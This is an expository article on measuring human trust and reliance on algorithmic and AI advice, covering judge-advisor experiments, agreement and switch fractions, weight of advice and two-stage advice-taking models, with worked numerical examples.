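# Measuring Trust in Machine-Learning Recommendations by Whether People Change Their Judgements

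## How a changed answer became a measure of trust

Researchers who study how people use machine-learning models (programs that learn from past cases to predict new ones) often measure trust by whether people change their answers. A person answers a question, sees the model's answer, and may then answer again. If the second answer moves to the model's, the researchers count this as a sign of trust. Psychologists developed the method in the 1990s to study how people take advice from one another. Others have since applied it to statistical forecasts, predictive models and, most recently, conversational assistants.

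Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) used a very simple form of this method in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task market, each read about forty pairs of people who had met at a real speed-dating event. For each pair, the screen listed the dater's age, gender, race and field of study, and some basic facts about the partner. It also showed how the dater had divided 100 points among six qualities, such as sincerity and ambition, according to how much each one mattered, and how the dater had scored the partner on those qualities. The worker made an initial judgement, yes or no, about whether the dater would want to see the partner again. The model's own yes or no, the recommendation, then appeared, and the worker kept or changed the first answer to give a final judgement. Workers never learned whether any particular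 answer was right. Yin and her co-authors chose dating because it takes no special expertise and because dating websites already used models of this kind.

Suppose the worker answers no, the model recommends yes, and the worker changes to yes. To infer trust from these answers, the researchers have to assume that the worker would have stayed with no without the recommendation, and that the worker changed the answer because he or she expected the model to be right. The order of events supports the first assumption fairly well, since the worker had already committed to an answer and saw no other new information before revising it. The second assumption is shakier, because people also defer out of politeness or self-doubt.

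### Trust, reliance and questionnaires

The word "trust" had no settled meaning when engineers took it up. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, collected definitions from several disciplines and found that some authors meant an expectation, some a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and some a piece of behaviour. Their own definition, which much of the later research adopted, makes trust an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour. In the speed-dating trial, the worker relies on the model by letting the recommendation determine or shift the answer. (The vulnerability there is slight. Some workers stood to earn ten cents for each correct final judgement, and the others had no money riding on their answers at all.)

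Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance using a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour so far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than the controller saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. Trust therefore guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, so a researcher who observes reliance has to infer trust.

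One reason to measure behaviour instead of asking people whether they trust a system is that the damage comes from what they do. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. They also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) gave the same reason for preferring behavioural measures when people make decisions with AI. They said that behaviour is what ultimately matters in such decisions and that self-reported trust may be a poor guide to it.

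Questionnaires also have faults, which *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (Elhamdadi, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) describes. Two people with the same degree of trust may pick different numbers on the scale. Researchers rarely tell participants what they mean by trust, so it is unclear what the participants are rating. The most awkward case is a twelve-item scale for trust in automated systems, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000 with a warning that it still needed validation. By 2019 it had appeared in 179 papers. Gutzwiller and colleagues then tested it and found that trust scores were significantly higher when the favourable items came first than when the unfavourable items came first or the order was random.

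Measuring behaviour caused confusion because many researchers still called the result "trust". Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments on whether explaining a model's output makes people trust it more. Lai and Tan defined trust as the share of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction, and found that certain explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a survey scale and found no effect. The results need not conflict, because the teams measured different things. Scharowski and colleagues recommend that researchers use scales to measure trust and call the behavioural measures reliance. That seems the right vocabulary, but it leaves open how much trust and reliance can reveal about each other. Yin and colleagues collected both kinds of measure. After the last trial, each worker rated from one to ten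 how much they had trusted the algorithm's predictions. The ratings were consistent with the revisions, but Yin and colleagues still warned that trust is "notoriously difficult to isolate and measure".

### From human advisors to models

The trial format of answer, advice and second answer comes from psychology. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced what psychologists now call the judge-advisor system in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) reports that they saw a gap between two bodies of research. Researchers who studied group decisions looked mostly at equal partners deciding together, while those who studied individual decisions left other people out. Neither group covered cases such as a patient consulting a doctor. In the judge-advisor design, one person, the judge, is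 responsible for the answer, and the advisor only recommends. The judge usually forms an opinion alone, receives the advice, and then gives a final answer, which may differ from the first.

Psychologists first used the design to find out why people take advice. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, trained people to a low, medium or high level on a judgement task, then withdrew feedback and offered advice. Everyone took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, as people trying to be accurate would. But experienced judges also took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help outright, and they took about twice as much on the most important judgements, apparently to share responsibility for a possible mistake. Only the wish to be accurate has much to do with expecting the advisor to be right, but the measure has reflected all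 three motives from early on.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, added two findings that later work on algorithms adopted. People give advice less weight than their own opinion, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. They also form a view of an advisor's quality quickly, and an advisor can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Reputation is a belief about the source of the advice, and it carries over from one question to the next.

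Meanwhile, live advisors became less common in the experiments. Sniezek and Buckley had used real participants as advisors, whose advice reached the judges without further interaction. Many later researchers instead showed judges computer-generated numbers or answers from earlier studies. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked students for the dates of fifteen historical events. In his sample trial, the question is when the Suez Canal opened, the student's initial judgement is 1905, and "advisor K" has answered 1830. Advisor K's estimate came from a pool of fifty that other students had supplied, and the advisor for the next question is labelled with a different letter.

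When advice is shown as a number on a screen, an algorithm can supply it without any other change to the procedure. Lim and O'Connor studied such advice as early as 1995, the year of Sniezek and Buckley's paper, by letting people combine their own forecasts with statistical ones. According to Treffenstädt, people discounted the statistical forecasts even though these were better than their own, and even when the researchers showed them the outcomes. Psychologists later disagreed about whether people discount advice more because it comes from an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it outperforms human forecasters, while Logg and colleagues found that people give predictions more credence when they think an algorithm, rather than a human expert, made them.

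By then, the models were often built with machine learning. Yin and colleagues took their design from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who had tested in 2018 whether people follow a model more readily when they can see how it works. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) dates the surge in such studies to around 2020, typically with models that predict a single label, such as the yes or no in the speed-dating trial. Kostopoulou (2026), in *Advice taking in medical decision making*, notes that the older experiments mostly asked lay people everyday questions with little at stake, whereas recent ones also give experts professional problems.

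Researchers have also used the design to study conversations with AI systems, although it suits them less well. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, talked with an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. A change from approval to rejection counted as following the assistant's advice. Such a question has no correct answer, but the measure doesn't need one because it compares the person's decisions only with the advice.

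### Following, agreeing and revising

Researchers often write that people "followed" a model, but they use the word for quite different kinds of records. The speed-dating question is enough to show the differences. Suppose the model recommends yes.

| Initial judgement | Final judgement | Does the person agree with the recommendation? | Has the person revised towards it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on record | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
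| Yes | Yes | Yes | No, there was nothing to revise |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No, the person moved away from it |

In the top row, the person saw the recommendation together with the question and gave one answer. This is following without a prior answer, and it is how people use most advice in ordinary life. But the person might have answered yes anyway. Agreement covers all of the top three rows, so a person who happens to think as the model does will score high on it without ever having been influenced. Revision towards the recommendation occurs only in the third row, and a researcher can recognise it only if an initial judgement was recorded. Zhang and colleagues called switching the stricter measure because it takes a deliberate act, whereas agreement may occur without one.

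Most researchers who care about the difference now collect people's initial judgement before showing them the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty had people answer before and after seeing the advice, and four showed the advice together with the question (some did both). The review included only experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, so the proportion that collect an initial judgement may well be lower across the field.

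A person who gives no initial judgement may still have one. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had students estimate the calories in various foods with the help of six other people's estimates. Some students saw the name of the food, while the rest saw only a letter in its place and had to rely on the advice. In one of the experiments neither group gave an initial estimate, yet the two groups used the advice differently. The final answers of students who knew the food lay 69 calories on average from the mean of the six estimates, against 43 for students who saw only a letter. Apparently the students who knew the food had formed a private estimate and favoured the advice that lay near it. Asking for an initial judgement therefore records an opinion that people often already have. Without that record, researchers cannot tell whether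 a person weighed the advice against an existing opinion or had none.

### Belief about the question and belief about the model

In the speed-dating trial, the person judging holds two beliefs. The first is about how likely one dater is to want to see the other again. The second, called the accuracy belief, is the person's estimate of how often the model is right. A recommendation should change the first belief, and the accuracy belief should determine how much it changes.

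A little probability theory makes the dependence exact. Let c be the worker's confidence in the initial judgement, and a the accuracy belief. Suppose that the model is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the worker's. When the recommendation contradicts the initial judgement, the probability that the recommendation is right becomes

a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c]

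This probability is more than one half exactly when a is greater than c, so the worker should switch when she thinks the model's accuracy is higher than her confidence in her own answer. Suppose she thinks the model is right 80% of the time, and it recommends yes after she has answered no. If she was 70% sure of her no, the recommendation has a 63% chance of being right, and she should switch. If she was 90% sure, that chance is only 31%, and she should keep her answer. Her belief about the model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a refusal to switch is weak evidence that a person thinks poorly of the model. In the second case, the recommendation should still lower her confidence in no from 90% to 69%, but a record of only yes and no answers doesn't show that change.

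Numerical answers make the movement visible. If Yaniv's student believes that advisor K knows as much about canals as he does, and that their errors are unrelated, he has no reason to favour either estimate and should settle about halfway between 1905 and 1830. That gives 1867 or 1868, close to the canal's actual opening in 1869, although each estimate is more than 35 years out. Such a close result is lucky, but Yaniv explains that errors that don't share a common bias generally tend to cancel in an average. A judge can therefore have good reason to move a long way towards an advisor he considers no better than himself.

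The two beliefs also respond to different evidence. The recommendation is mainly evidence about the daters, while the outcome of the date is evidence about the model and may lower the accuracy belief long after the worker has entered a final judgement. In Lee and See's scheme, the accuracy belief is one of the beliefs that underlie trust, and trust guides reliance. A change in the accuracy belief should therefore eventually affect reliance, but it doesn't always. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received advice from human advisors of differing quality. Their estimates of how often an advisor erred correlated with the advisor's actual record, but their reliance on the advice did not. If the researchers had looked only at reliance, they would have concluded that participants hadn't noticed the differences in quality.

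## Counting how often people switch

When a question allows only yes or no, nobody can move part of the way towards the model, so researchers count changed answers instead. Yin and colleagues defined two scores, which many later researchers have adopted, and calculated both for each worker over each block of twenty speed-dating trials:

agreement fraction = (trials on which the final judgement matches the recommendation) / (all trials)

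switch fraction = (trials on which the initial judgement differs from the recommendation and the final judgement matches it) / (all trials on which the initial judgement differs from the recommendation)

Dividing by all trials ensures that everyone's score covers the same questions, and it works even if nobody recorded an initial judgement. But the count then includes trials on which the person had already given the model's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does not count these trials as evidence of reliance. The switch fraction also leaves them out, so its denominator contains only trials on which the person's initial answer differed from the model's.

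### Two people over twenty trials

Suppose two people each judge the same twenty speed-dating pairs with the same model.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial judgement matches the recommendation | 12 | 16 |
| Of these, person moves away from the recommendation | 1 | 0 |
| Initial judgement differs from the recommendation | 8 | 4 |
| Of these, person switches to the recommendation | 3 | 0 |
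| Final judgement matches the recommendation | 14 | 16 |
| Agreement fraction | 14/20 = 0.70 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Switch fraction | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0/4 = 0 |

The agreement fraction ranks B above A, although the model never changed any of B's answers. B may be a good judge of romantic interest or may share the model's mistakes, but in either case B would have scored 0.80 without seeing the model's recommendations.

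A little algebra shows where the agreement fraction comes from. Let p be the share of trials on which the initial judgement matches the recommendation, k the share of those answers that the person keeps, and s the switch fraction. Then

agreement fraction = p × k + (1 − p) × s

For A, the agreement fraction is 0.6 × 11/12 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70. For B, it is 0.8 + 0 = 0.8. The recommendation can't affect p, the fraction of trials on which the person's initial judgement matches the model's, because the person makes that judgement before seeing the recommendation. Yet p usually accounts for most of the agreement fraction. The switch fraction is multiplied by 1 − p, so if people initially agree with the model on 70% of trials, a rise of ten percentage points in switching adds only three percentage points to the agreement fraction.

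*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports a rise in agreement that may have had little to do with switching. In the study, 260 crowdworkers each judged fifty cases about income, reoffending or speed dating, with advice from one, three or five AI models. When the models disagreed, matching the majority counted as agreement. Among people who predicted whether defendants would reoffend, the mean agreement fraction was significantly higher with five models (0.85) than with one (0.80). The mean switch fraction was 0.40 with five models and 0.33 with one, but this difference was not statistically significant. Tsuchiya and Baba concluded that the larger panel had not increased reliance.

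The formula suggests where the extra agreement came from. If hardly anyone moved away from the advice, those averages imply that initial judgements matched the recommendation about 70% of the time with one model and 75% with five. These estimates are rough because the formula holds exactly for each person but only approximately for averages. They attribute about three of the five points of extra agreement to initial agreement and two to switching. This is plausible because a majority of five models tends to be right more often than one model, so it should match a sensible first guess more often.

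Still, the result doesn't show that switching stayed the same. Each group had fewer than thirty people, and their switch fractions varied so much that the difference of 0.07 has a standard error of about 0.07. The experiment could easily have missed a real increase of that size. When Tsuchiya and Baba instead compared unanimous panels of three with split ones, both scores differed clearly. In the income task, people followed unanimous advice more readily, with an agreement fraction of 0.97 against 0.73 for split panels and a switch fraction of 0.84 against 0.44.

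### The price of counting only disagreements

The switch fraction leaves out most of the data, and A's score uses only eight of twenty trials. If A is equally likely to switch on each of the eight, independently of the others, the standard error is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625 / 8, which is about 0.17. The same calculation for A's agreement fraction gives about 0.10. Halving the error in the switch fraction would take 32 disagreements, or eighty trials at the same rate of disagreement. B's score is even less reliable because it uses only four disagreements. A person who switches with probability 0.375 would have a 15% chance of never switching in four disagreements, so B may be no more stubborn than A.

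Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, make the same complaint in general terms. The switch fraction is a conditional rate, which they consider harder to interpret than an ordinary one, and its confidence intervals are usually wider because it uses fewer cases. In the experiments by Tsuchiya and Baba, the standard deviation between people ranged from 0.22 to 0.30 for the switch fraction, but only from 0.07 to 0.12 for the agreement fraction. With about fifteen disagreements per person, chance would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.13, which accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the switch fraction. The rest presumably reflects real differences in how readily people switch, or in the cases on which they disagreed.

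Counting only the trials where a person initially disagreed with the model creates a problem, because each person's initial judgements determine which trials count. Someone who knows a subject well will disagree with a good model mostly where the model is wrong, and so has good reason not to switch, while someone who guesses will disagree on a more or less random set of cases. If the expert switches less often, that may only be because the recommendations they disagreed with were worse. The two people may also differ in how confident they are on the trials that count, which affects whether they should switch.

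Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are safer. In their first experiment, Yin and colleagues showed every worker the same dating events with the same recommendations, regardless of the accuracy they had stated for the model. The groups should therefore have disagreed with the model on similar trials, at least before workers learned how well it had done. Tsuchiya and Baba couldn't assume this when they compared panels of different sizes, because the majority's recommendation could change with the size of the panel.

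A person who never disagrees with the model has no switch fraction, since 0/0 has no value. This is rare over fifty trials, but over six trials with 70% initial agreement it would happen to about 12% of people. Leaving these people out removes those whose opinions are closest to the model's. Giving them a zero treats them as if they had refused to switch, when they never had the chance. Researchers can avoid the problem by pooling everyone's disagreements, but that gives more weight to people who disagree often. For A and B, the average of the two individual scores is 0.19, while the pooled score is 3/12, or 0.25.

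### Scores without an initial judgement

Some researchers never ask for an initial judgement, often because the person would have nothing to base one on. Yu, Taib and colleagues (2016), in *Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy*, simulated a factory that made drinking glasses. A warning light came on when an automatic monitor classed a glass as faulty and stayed off otherwise. The participant, who knew nothing else about the glass, then chose to pass it or examine it, and afterwards saw its true condition. The reliance score was the proportion of decisions that matched the monitor's suggestion. Since a single trial can only score 0 or 1, Yu and colleagues averaged scores over ten trials at a time.

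Campagner and colleagues classify this kind of score as a measure of agreement because it ignores what the person would have decided alone. Their objection is generally right, but it matters less in the glass factory. Participants there couldn't form their own opinion of a glass they hadn't seen, so nobody could score high merely because their own judgement agreed with the monitor's. They could still have matched it by luck. Someone who tossed a coin for every glass would score about 0.5, so that score, rather than zero, indicates no reliance.

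The glass factory experiment has a different weakness, because its score may barely change even when a participant's belief about the monitor's accuracy changes a lot. If both kinds of wrong decision are equally bad, a participant who thinks the monitor is right more than half the time about good and faulty glasses alike should follow it on every trial, whether they put its accuracy at 70% or 95%. The scores stayed above 0.9 for all four monitors, including the worst, which was wrong on 30% of glasses.

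A year later the same group used a different formula. Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017), in *User Trust Dynamics*, took the absolute difference between the number of recommendations a person followed and the number he or she opposed, and divided it by their total:

reliance score = |followed − opposed| / (followed + opposed)

Someone who follows all ten recommendations scores 1, and someone who follows five and opposes five scores 0. But someone who opposes all ten also scores 1. Yu and colleagues intended this, since a person who always reverses the advice is basing every decision on it. Reversing the advice may also be sensible, because if a monitor is wrong about 90% of glasses, a person who always does the opposite will be right about 90% of them.

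This makes the score a measure of how much people use the information in a recommendation, whether or not they believe it. Yu and colleagues expected that people using monitors of 10% to 20% accuracy would report low trust but have high reliance scores. They didn't test this, as all their monitors were at least 70% accurate. A researcher who saw only the score couldn't tell such people from those who readily followed the recommendations. The score also overstates reliance in short runs, because taking the absolute value makes every chance imbalance positive. Over ten trials, a person who tosses a coin for each glass would average about 0.25 rather than 0.

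Where people do have other information, a control group can stand in for the missing initial judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who received a recommendation with a control group who judged the same cases without AI. It calculates an acceptance rate for each case by dividing the difference between the groups' average decisions by the share of the control group whose answer differs from the recommendation. The difference measures how much decisions changed, and the share measures how much they could have changed.

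If everyone behaved as A does, 40% of the control group's answers would differ from the recommendation, compared with 30% in the group that saw it. The acceptance rate would be 10/40, or 0.25, which is lower than A's switch fraction of 0.375. The comparison between groups shows only net movement, so A's one move away from the recommendation cancels one of the three switches to it. It also doesn't show which people switched.

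The researchers set the acceptance rate to zero when the whole control group already agreed with the AI, even though nobody could have switched to its answer. They also set it to zero when it was negative, meaning people had moved away from the recommendation, or when it came out above 1. Zeros for unanimous groups lower the average acceptance rate, while zeros in place of negative values raise it, so the net effect depends on how often each case occurs.

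### Switching by chance

A person who is unsure of an answer may change it on a second attempt without any influence from the model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* includes a correction for this. Participants answered thirty questions with two options each and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and answered those again. In the last of the five conversations, the assistant always argued against the participant's initial judgement. The researchers took the probability of switching by chance to be

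(1 − c)/2

where c is the initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain never switches by chance, and someone who is wholly unsure does so half the time. With a confidence of 0.2, the baseline is (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4.

We would get the same formula if the person kept their answer with probability c and otherwise picked again at random, with half of the random picks landing on the other option. This c differs from the one in the previous section, which was the probability that the initial judgement is correct. A person who thinks the two options equally likely has a c of 0 here, rather than 0.5. A c of 0.2 here corresponds to being 60% sure, so the 40% baseline is the probability that the person gives to the other answer.

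The correction makes a large difference when people are unsure. The researchers deliberately picked a low-confidence question for the last conversation, where the baseline averaged 40%. Participants switched 79% of the time, so the assistant clearly had an effect, but the raw rate would exaggerate it. For A, the correction could remove the effect altogether. If A's confidence on the eight disagreements averaged 0.25, the baseline would be 0.375, equal to the share of them on which A switched.

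The baseline can be wrong, though, if people interpret the slider differently from how the formula assumes. Someone who considers the two options equally likely might well set it at 50%, meaning a 50% chance of being right. The formula then gives a baseline of 25% instead of 50%, so the measure attributes to the assistant switches that would have happened anyway.

In other experiments the baseline may be too high. The students with the assistant answered thirty questions before returning to any of them, whereas the speed-dating workers revised each answer as soon as they saw the recommendation. People who have only just chosen an answer probably don't pick again at random. A group that answered twice without advice would show how often people change their minds on their own.

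Switches away from the model's recommendation give a rough estimate of how often people change their answers by chance, without requiring extra participants. Participant A abandoned one of the twelve answers that matched the recommendation, or 8%, and few people would do that because of the advice. At the same rate, chance would explain less than one of A's three switches to the recommendation on the other eight trials. But 8% is probably too low an estimate of chance switching, because A was probably less sure of the answers that differed from the recommendation and may have grown surer of those that matched it.

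### Which scores researchers report

Researchers often report the agreement and switch fractions together. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight used the agreement fraction, eight used the switch fraction, and 16 reported how accurate the final decisions were. These counts probably understate how common the two fractions are, because the review left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

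*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the same two formulas as Yin and colleagues. Researchers who have compared the two measures generally prefer the switch fraction. *Why not both?* (2023) calls it the stronger indicator of reliance, but warns against reading either score as trust. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treats the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones as separate. The switch fraction estimates that probability for cases where the person first disagreed.

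Papers agree less on the names of the scores than on the formulas. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses "switch rate" for what Yin and colleagues call the switch fraction, whose denominator includes only initial disagreements. Campagner and colleagues define the switch fraction the same way when they review earlier work, but in their own framework they divide by all recommendations. They say the literature uses "switch rate" for the share of all recommendations after which people changed their answer in either direction, and "switch fraction" for the share after which they changed it to agree with the AI. On these definitions, A has a switch rate of 4/20 = 0.20 and a switch fraction of 3/20 = 0.15, compared with 0.375 on the usual definition. Anyone comparing switch fractions from two experiments therefore has to check the denominators first.

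Campagner and colleagues also propose an "influence index", which subtracts the initial agreement between person and AI from the final agreement. They use a statistic for agreement between raters, but percentages are enough to show the idea. A goes from 60% to 70% and scores 0.10, while B stays at 80% and scores 0. The index uses all twenty trials, gives B no credit for already agreeing with the model, and is defined even for someone who never disagrees with it. However, A could have gained at most 0.40 and B only 0.20, so a person who mostly agrees with the model at the start will score low however readily they switch.

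## Measuring how far people move

People who answer with a number seldom change it to match the advice exactly. A student who dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, sees an advisor's 1830 and settles on 1870 has clearly used the advice, yet a count of switches would miss it. Researchers instead calculate how much of the distance to the advice the person has covered:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

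According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, the weight of advice is the only one of the usual measures of reliance that extends to numerical answers. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give the example of a person who first answers 150, receives advice of 163 and changes to 155. The person has moved 5 of the 13 units towards the advice, so the weight is 5/13, or 0.38. The final judgement is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.38 on the advice and 0.62 on the first answer.

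Someone who stays at 150 gives the advice a weight of 0, and someone who changes to 163 gives it a weight of 1. A person who drops to 145 moves away from the advice and scores −0.38, while one who goes past it to 170 scores 1.54. Values below 0 or above 1 may be typing errors or second thoughts, but they can also make sense. For example, someone who thinks an advisor always guesses low might well go beyond the advice.

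Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, work out what the weight would reveal about someone who combines estimates by the rules of probability. They treat the person's own estimate and the advice as two noisy readings of the true value, with normally distributed errors. The precision of a reading is one divided by the variance of its errors. If r is the precision that the person attributes to the advice, divided by the precision of his or her own estimate, then

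weight of advice = r / (1 + r)

A weight of 0.5 means that the person considers the advice as precise as their own first answer, and a weight of 0.38 means that they consider it about 60% as precise. But this ratio, r, would also fall if the person became surer of their first answer without thinking any less of the advisor. The weight therefore reflects the person's beliefs about both the question and the advisor, as does a decision to switch.

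### When the advice is close to the first answer

If the advice equals the initial judgement, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Advice that is close to the initial judgement causes more trouble, because the weight is defined but can be very large. Suppose the person who answered 150 receives advice of 151 and changes to 155. The weight is 5, and a change to 145 would have given −5. If the same person had a weight of 0.3 on each of twenty other trials, the 5 would raise their average from 0.30 to 0.52.

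Researchers commonly drop trials on which the advice was very close to the person's first answer, or truncate the weights, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Truncation can make people appear to rely on advice they ignore. For example, someone who ignores all advice but wavers might, after advice of 163, change their answer from 150 to 155 half the time and to 145 the other half. Their true average weight is 0, but truncation sets the negative weights to 0 and raises the average to 0.19. For people who always adopt the advice but overshoot or undershoot a little, truncation pulls the average below 1. It also makes a person who deliberately moves away from an advisor look the same as one who pays no attention.

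Dropping the close trials creates a different problem, because people respond differently to close advice. Schultze and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that people gave advice less weight when it was very near their own estimate or very far from it. They were much more likely to keep their first answer when the advice was near. The absolute size of the revision, by contrast, kept growing with distance. A researcher who drops the near trials therefore discards many trials with no revision and will tend to report a higher average weight.

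These rules may matter little in practice. Liu and Sinchaisri asked 69 participants in a university course to forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. The participants then saw a number labelled as coming from an organisation's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers tried four minimum distances, with and without truncation, and no average weight changed by more than 0.03, whereas the method of averaging made a far larger difference.

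| Advice labelled as | Average of individual weights | Single weight fitted to all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

For the first column, Liu and Sinchaisri averaged each person's weights and then averaged across people. For the second, they used least squares to find the one weight that best predicted all the revisions. This method counts each trial in proportion to the square of the distance between the initial judgement and the advice. If someone ignores advice 10 units away and moves 60 units towards advice 100 units away, the plain average of the two weights is 0.30, but the fitted weight is 0.59, because the second trial counts a hundred times as much as the first.

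Enterprise AI ranks last in one column and first in the other. Neither ranking is reliable, because the differences between the averages were not statistically significant and the confidence intervals for the fitted weights overlap heavily. The sources also advised on different tasks. Still, a reader comparing a weight of 0.4 from one experiment with 0.6 from another should check that the researchers averaged in the same way.

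### Declining, adopting and compromising

Average weights for human advice have often fallen between 0.2 and 0.3, and psychologists took this as evidence that people favour their own opinions. But very different behaviour can produce the same average. If five people out of ten ignore the advice, four go exactly halfway and one adopts it, the average weight is 0.3, although nobody gave the advice that weight. Soll and Larrick pointed out in 2009 that real weights usually follow this pattern, with one peak at 0, another at 1 and a third in between. Himmelstein and Budescu found these peaks in all three studies they reanalysed.

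Their model therefore has two stages. A person first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise, and only a person who compromises goes on to choose a weight:

- weight = 0, with probability P(decline)
- weight = 1, with probability P(adopt)
- weight between 0 and 1, with probability 1 − P(decline) − P(adopt)

The weights of those who compromise follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. It has a mean μ and a precision φ, and enters the model as Beta(φμ, φ(1 − μ)). When φ is large, the compromises cluster tightly around μ. It follows that the average weight is

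P(adopt) + [1 − P(decline) − P(adopt)] × μ

For the ten people above, this is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. Suppose a change to the model's presentation raises the average to 0.4. One person who used to ignore the advice may now adopt it, which gives 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5. Or nobody may have changed strategy, but the four who compromise now go three-quarters of the way, which gives 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.75. We can't tell from the average which of these happened.

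Himmelstein and Budescu separate them by using one regression for the three probabilities and another for the compromises, so that a factor such as distance can have a different effect at each stage. They applied this to data from Schultze and colleagues, in which people estimated distances between European capitals. People gave little weight to advice close to their own estimates because they declined it outright. The general tendency to favour one's own estimate came from people who compromised but stayed closer to their own answer. Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first stage as a low-effort decision and the second as a high-effort one. That is plausible, but the weights alone don't show how much effort people made.

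The model uses a beta distribution, which only covers values from 0 to 1, so it can't handle weights outside that range. Researchers have to remove those weights or truncate them, and truncating a negative weight to 0 records a person who moved away from the advice as one who didn't move.

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, fitted a model of this kind to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common strategy overall, and complete adoption of advice was relatively rare. But strategies varied a great deal across both studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. The average weight in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to what people did in another, even if the two averages are equal.

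### Weights for human and algorithmic advice

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) is the largest collection of average weights, combining 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. It found that people moved 32% of the way towards the estimates of advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for good ones. Of the sample and task features examined, only this information about the advisor independently predicted the weight. The measure therefore responds to what people believe about an advisor, but the range is narrow, and people still moved about a third of the way towards advisors they had reason to think poor. Some of that may be politeness, and some may be sensible, because even a weak advisor's estimate can contain useful information.

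Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used weight of advice to test whether people prefer advice from an algorithm or a person. The tasks in their six experiments included making estimates about a visual stimulus and forecasting song popularity and romantic attraction. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. Mimikama's *People's opinions are given less attention than machine advice* reports that when people estimated someone's weight, they moved 45% of the way towards advice labelled as a computer's and 30% towards advice labelled as a person's. The advice was basically the same under both labels, so its content can't account for the difference.

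Logg and colleagues found that the preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another person's. It was also weaker among professionals who made forecasts regularly. They relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed these data, they found that the label affected only the first stage. Both lay people and experts were more likely to adopt advice outright if it came from an algorithm, but those who compromised did not move further towards it. The 15-point gap in the averages therefore seems to reflect a few more people adopting the advice outright, rather than everyone trusting the algorithm a little more.

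*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) examines whether people follow a model more closely if they can see how it works. The researchers first measured the distance between a person's final answer and the model's. Like the agreement fraction, that distance doesn't show whether the person revised their answer or started close to the model's, so they used weight of advice in their third experiment.

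In one experiment, 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk estimated the selling prices of twelve New York apartments. A model predicted each price from either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some workers saw the model's formula, in which each bathroom added $350,000 to the price, and others saw only its prediction. These variations made four groups, and a fifth saw the same predictions labelled "Human Expert".

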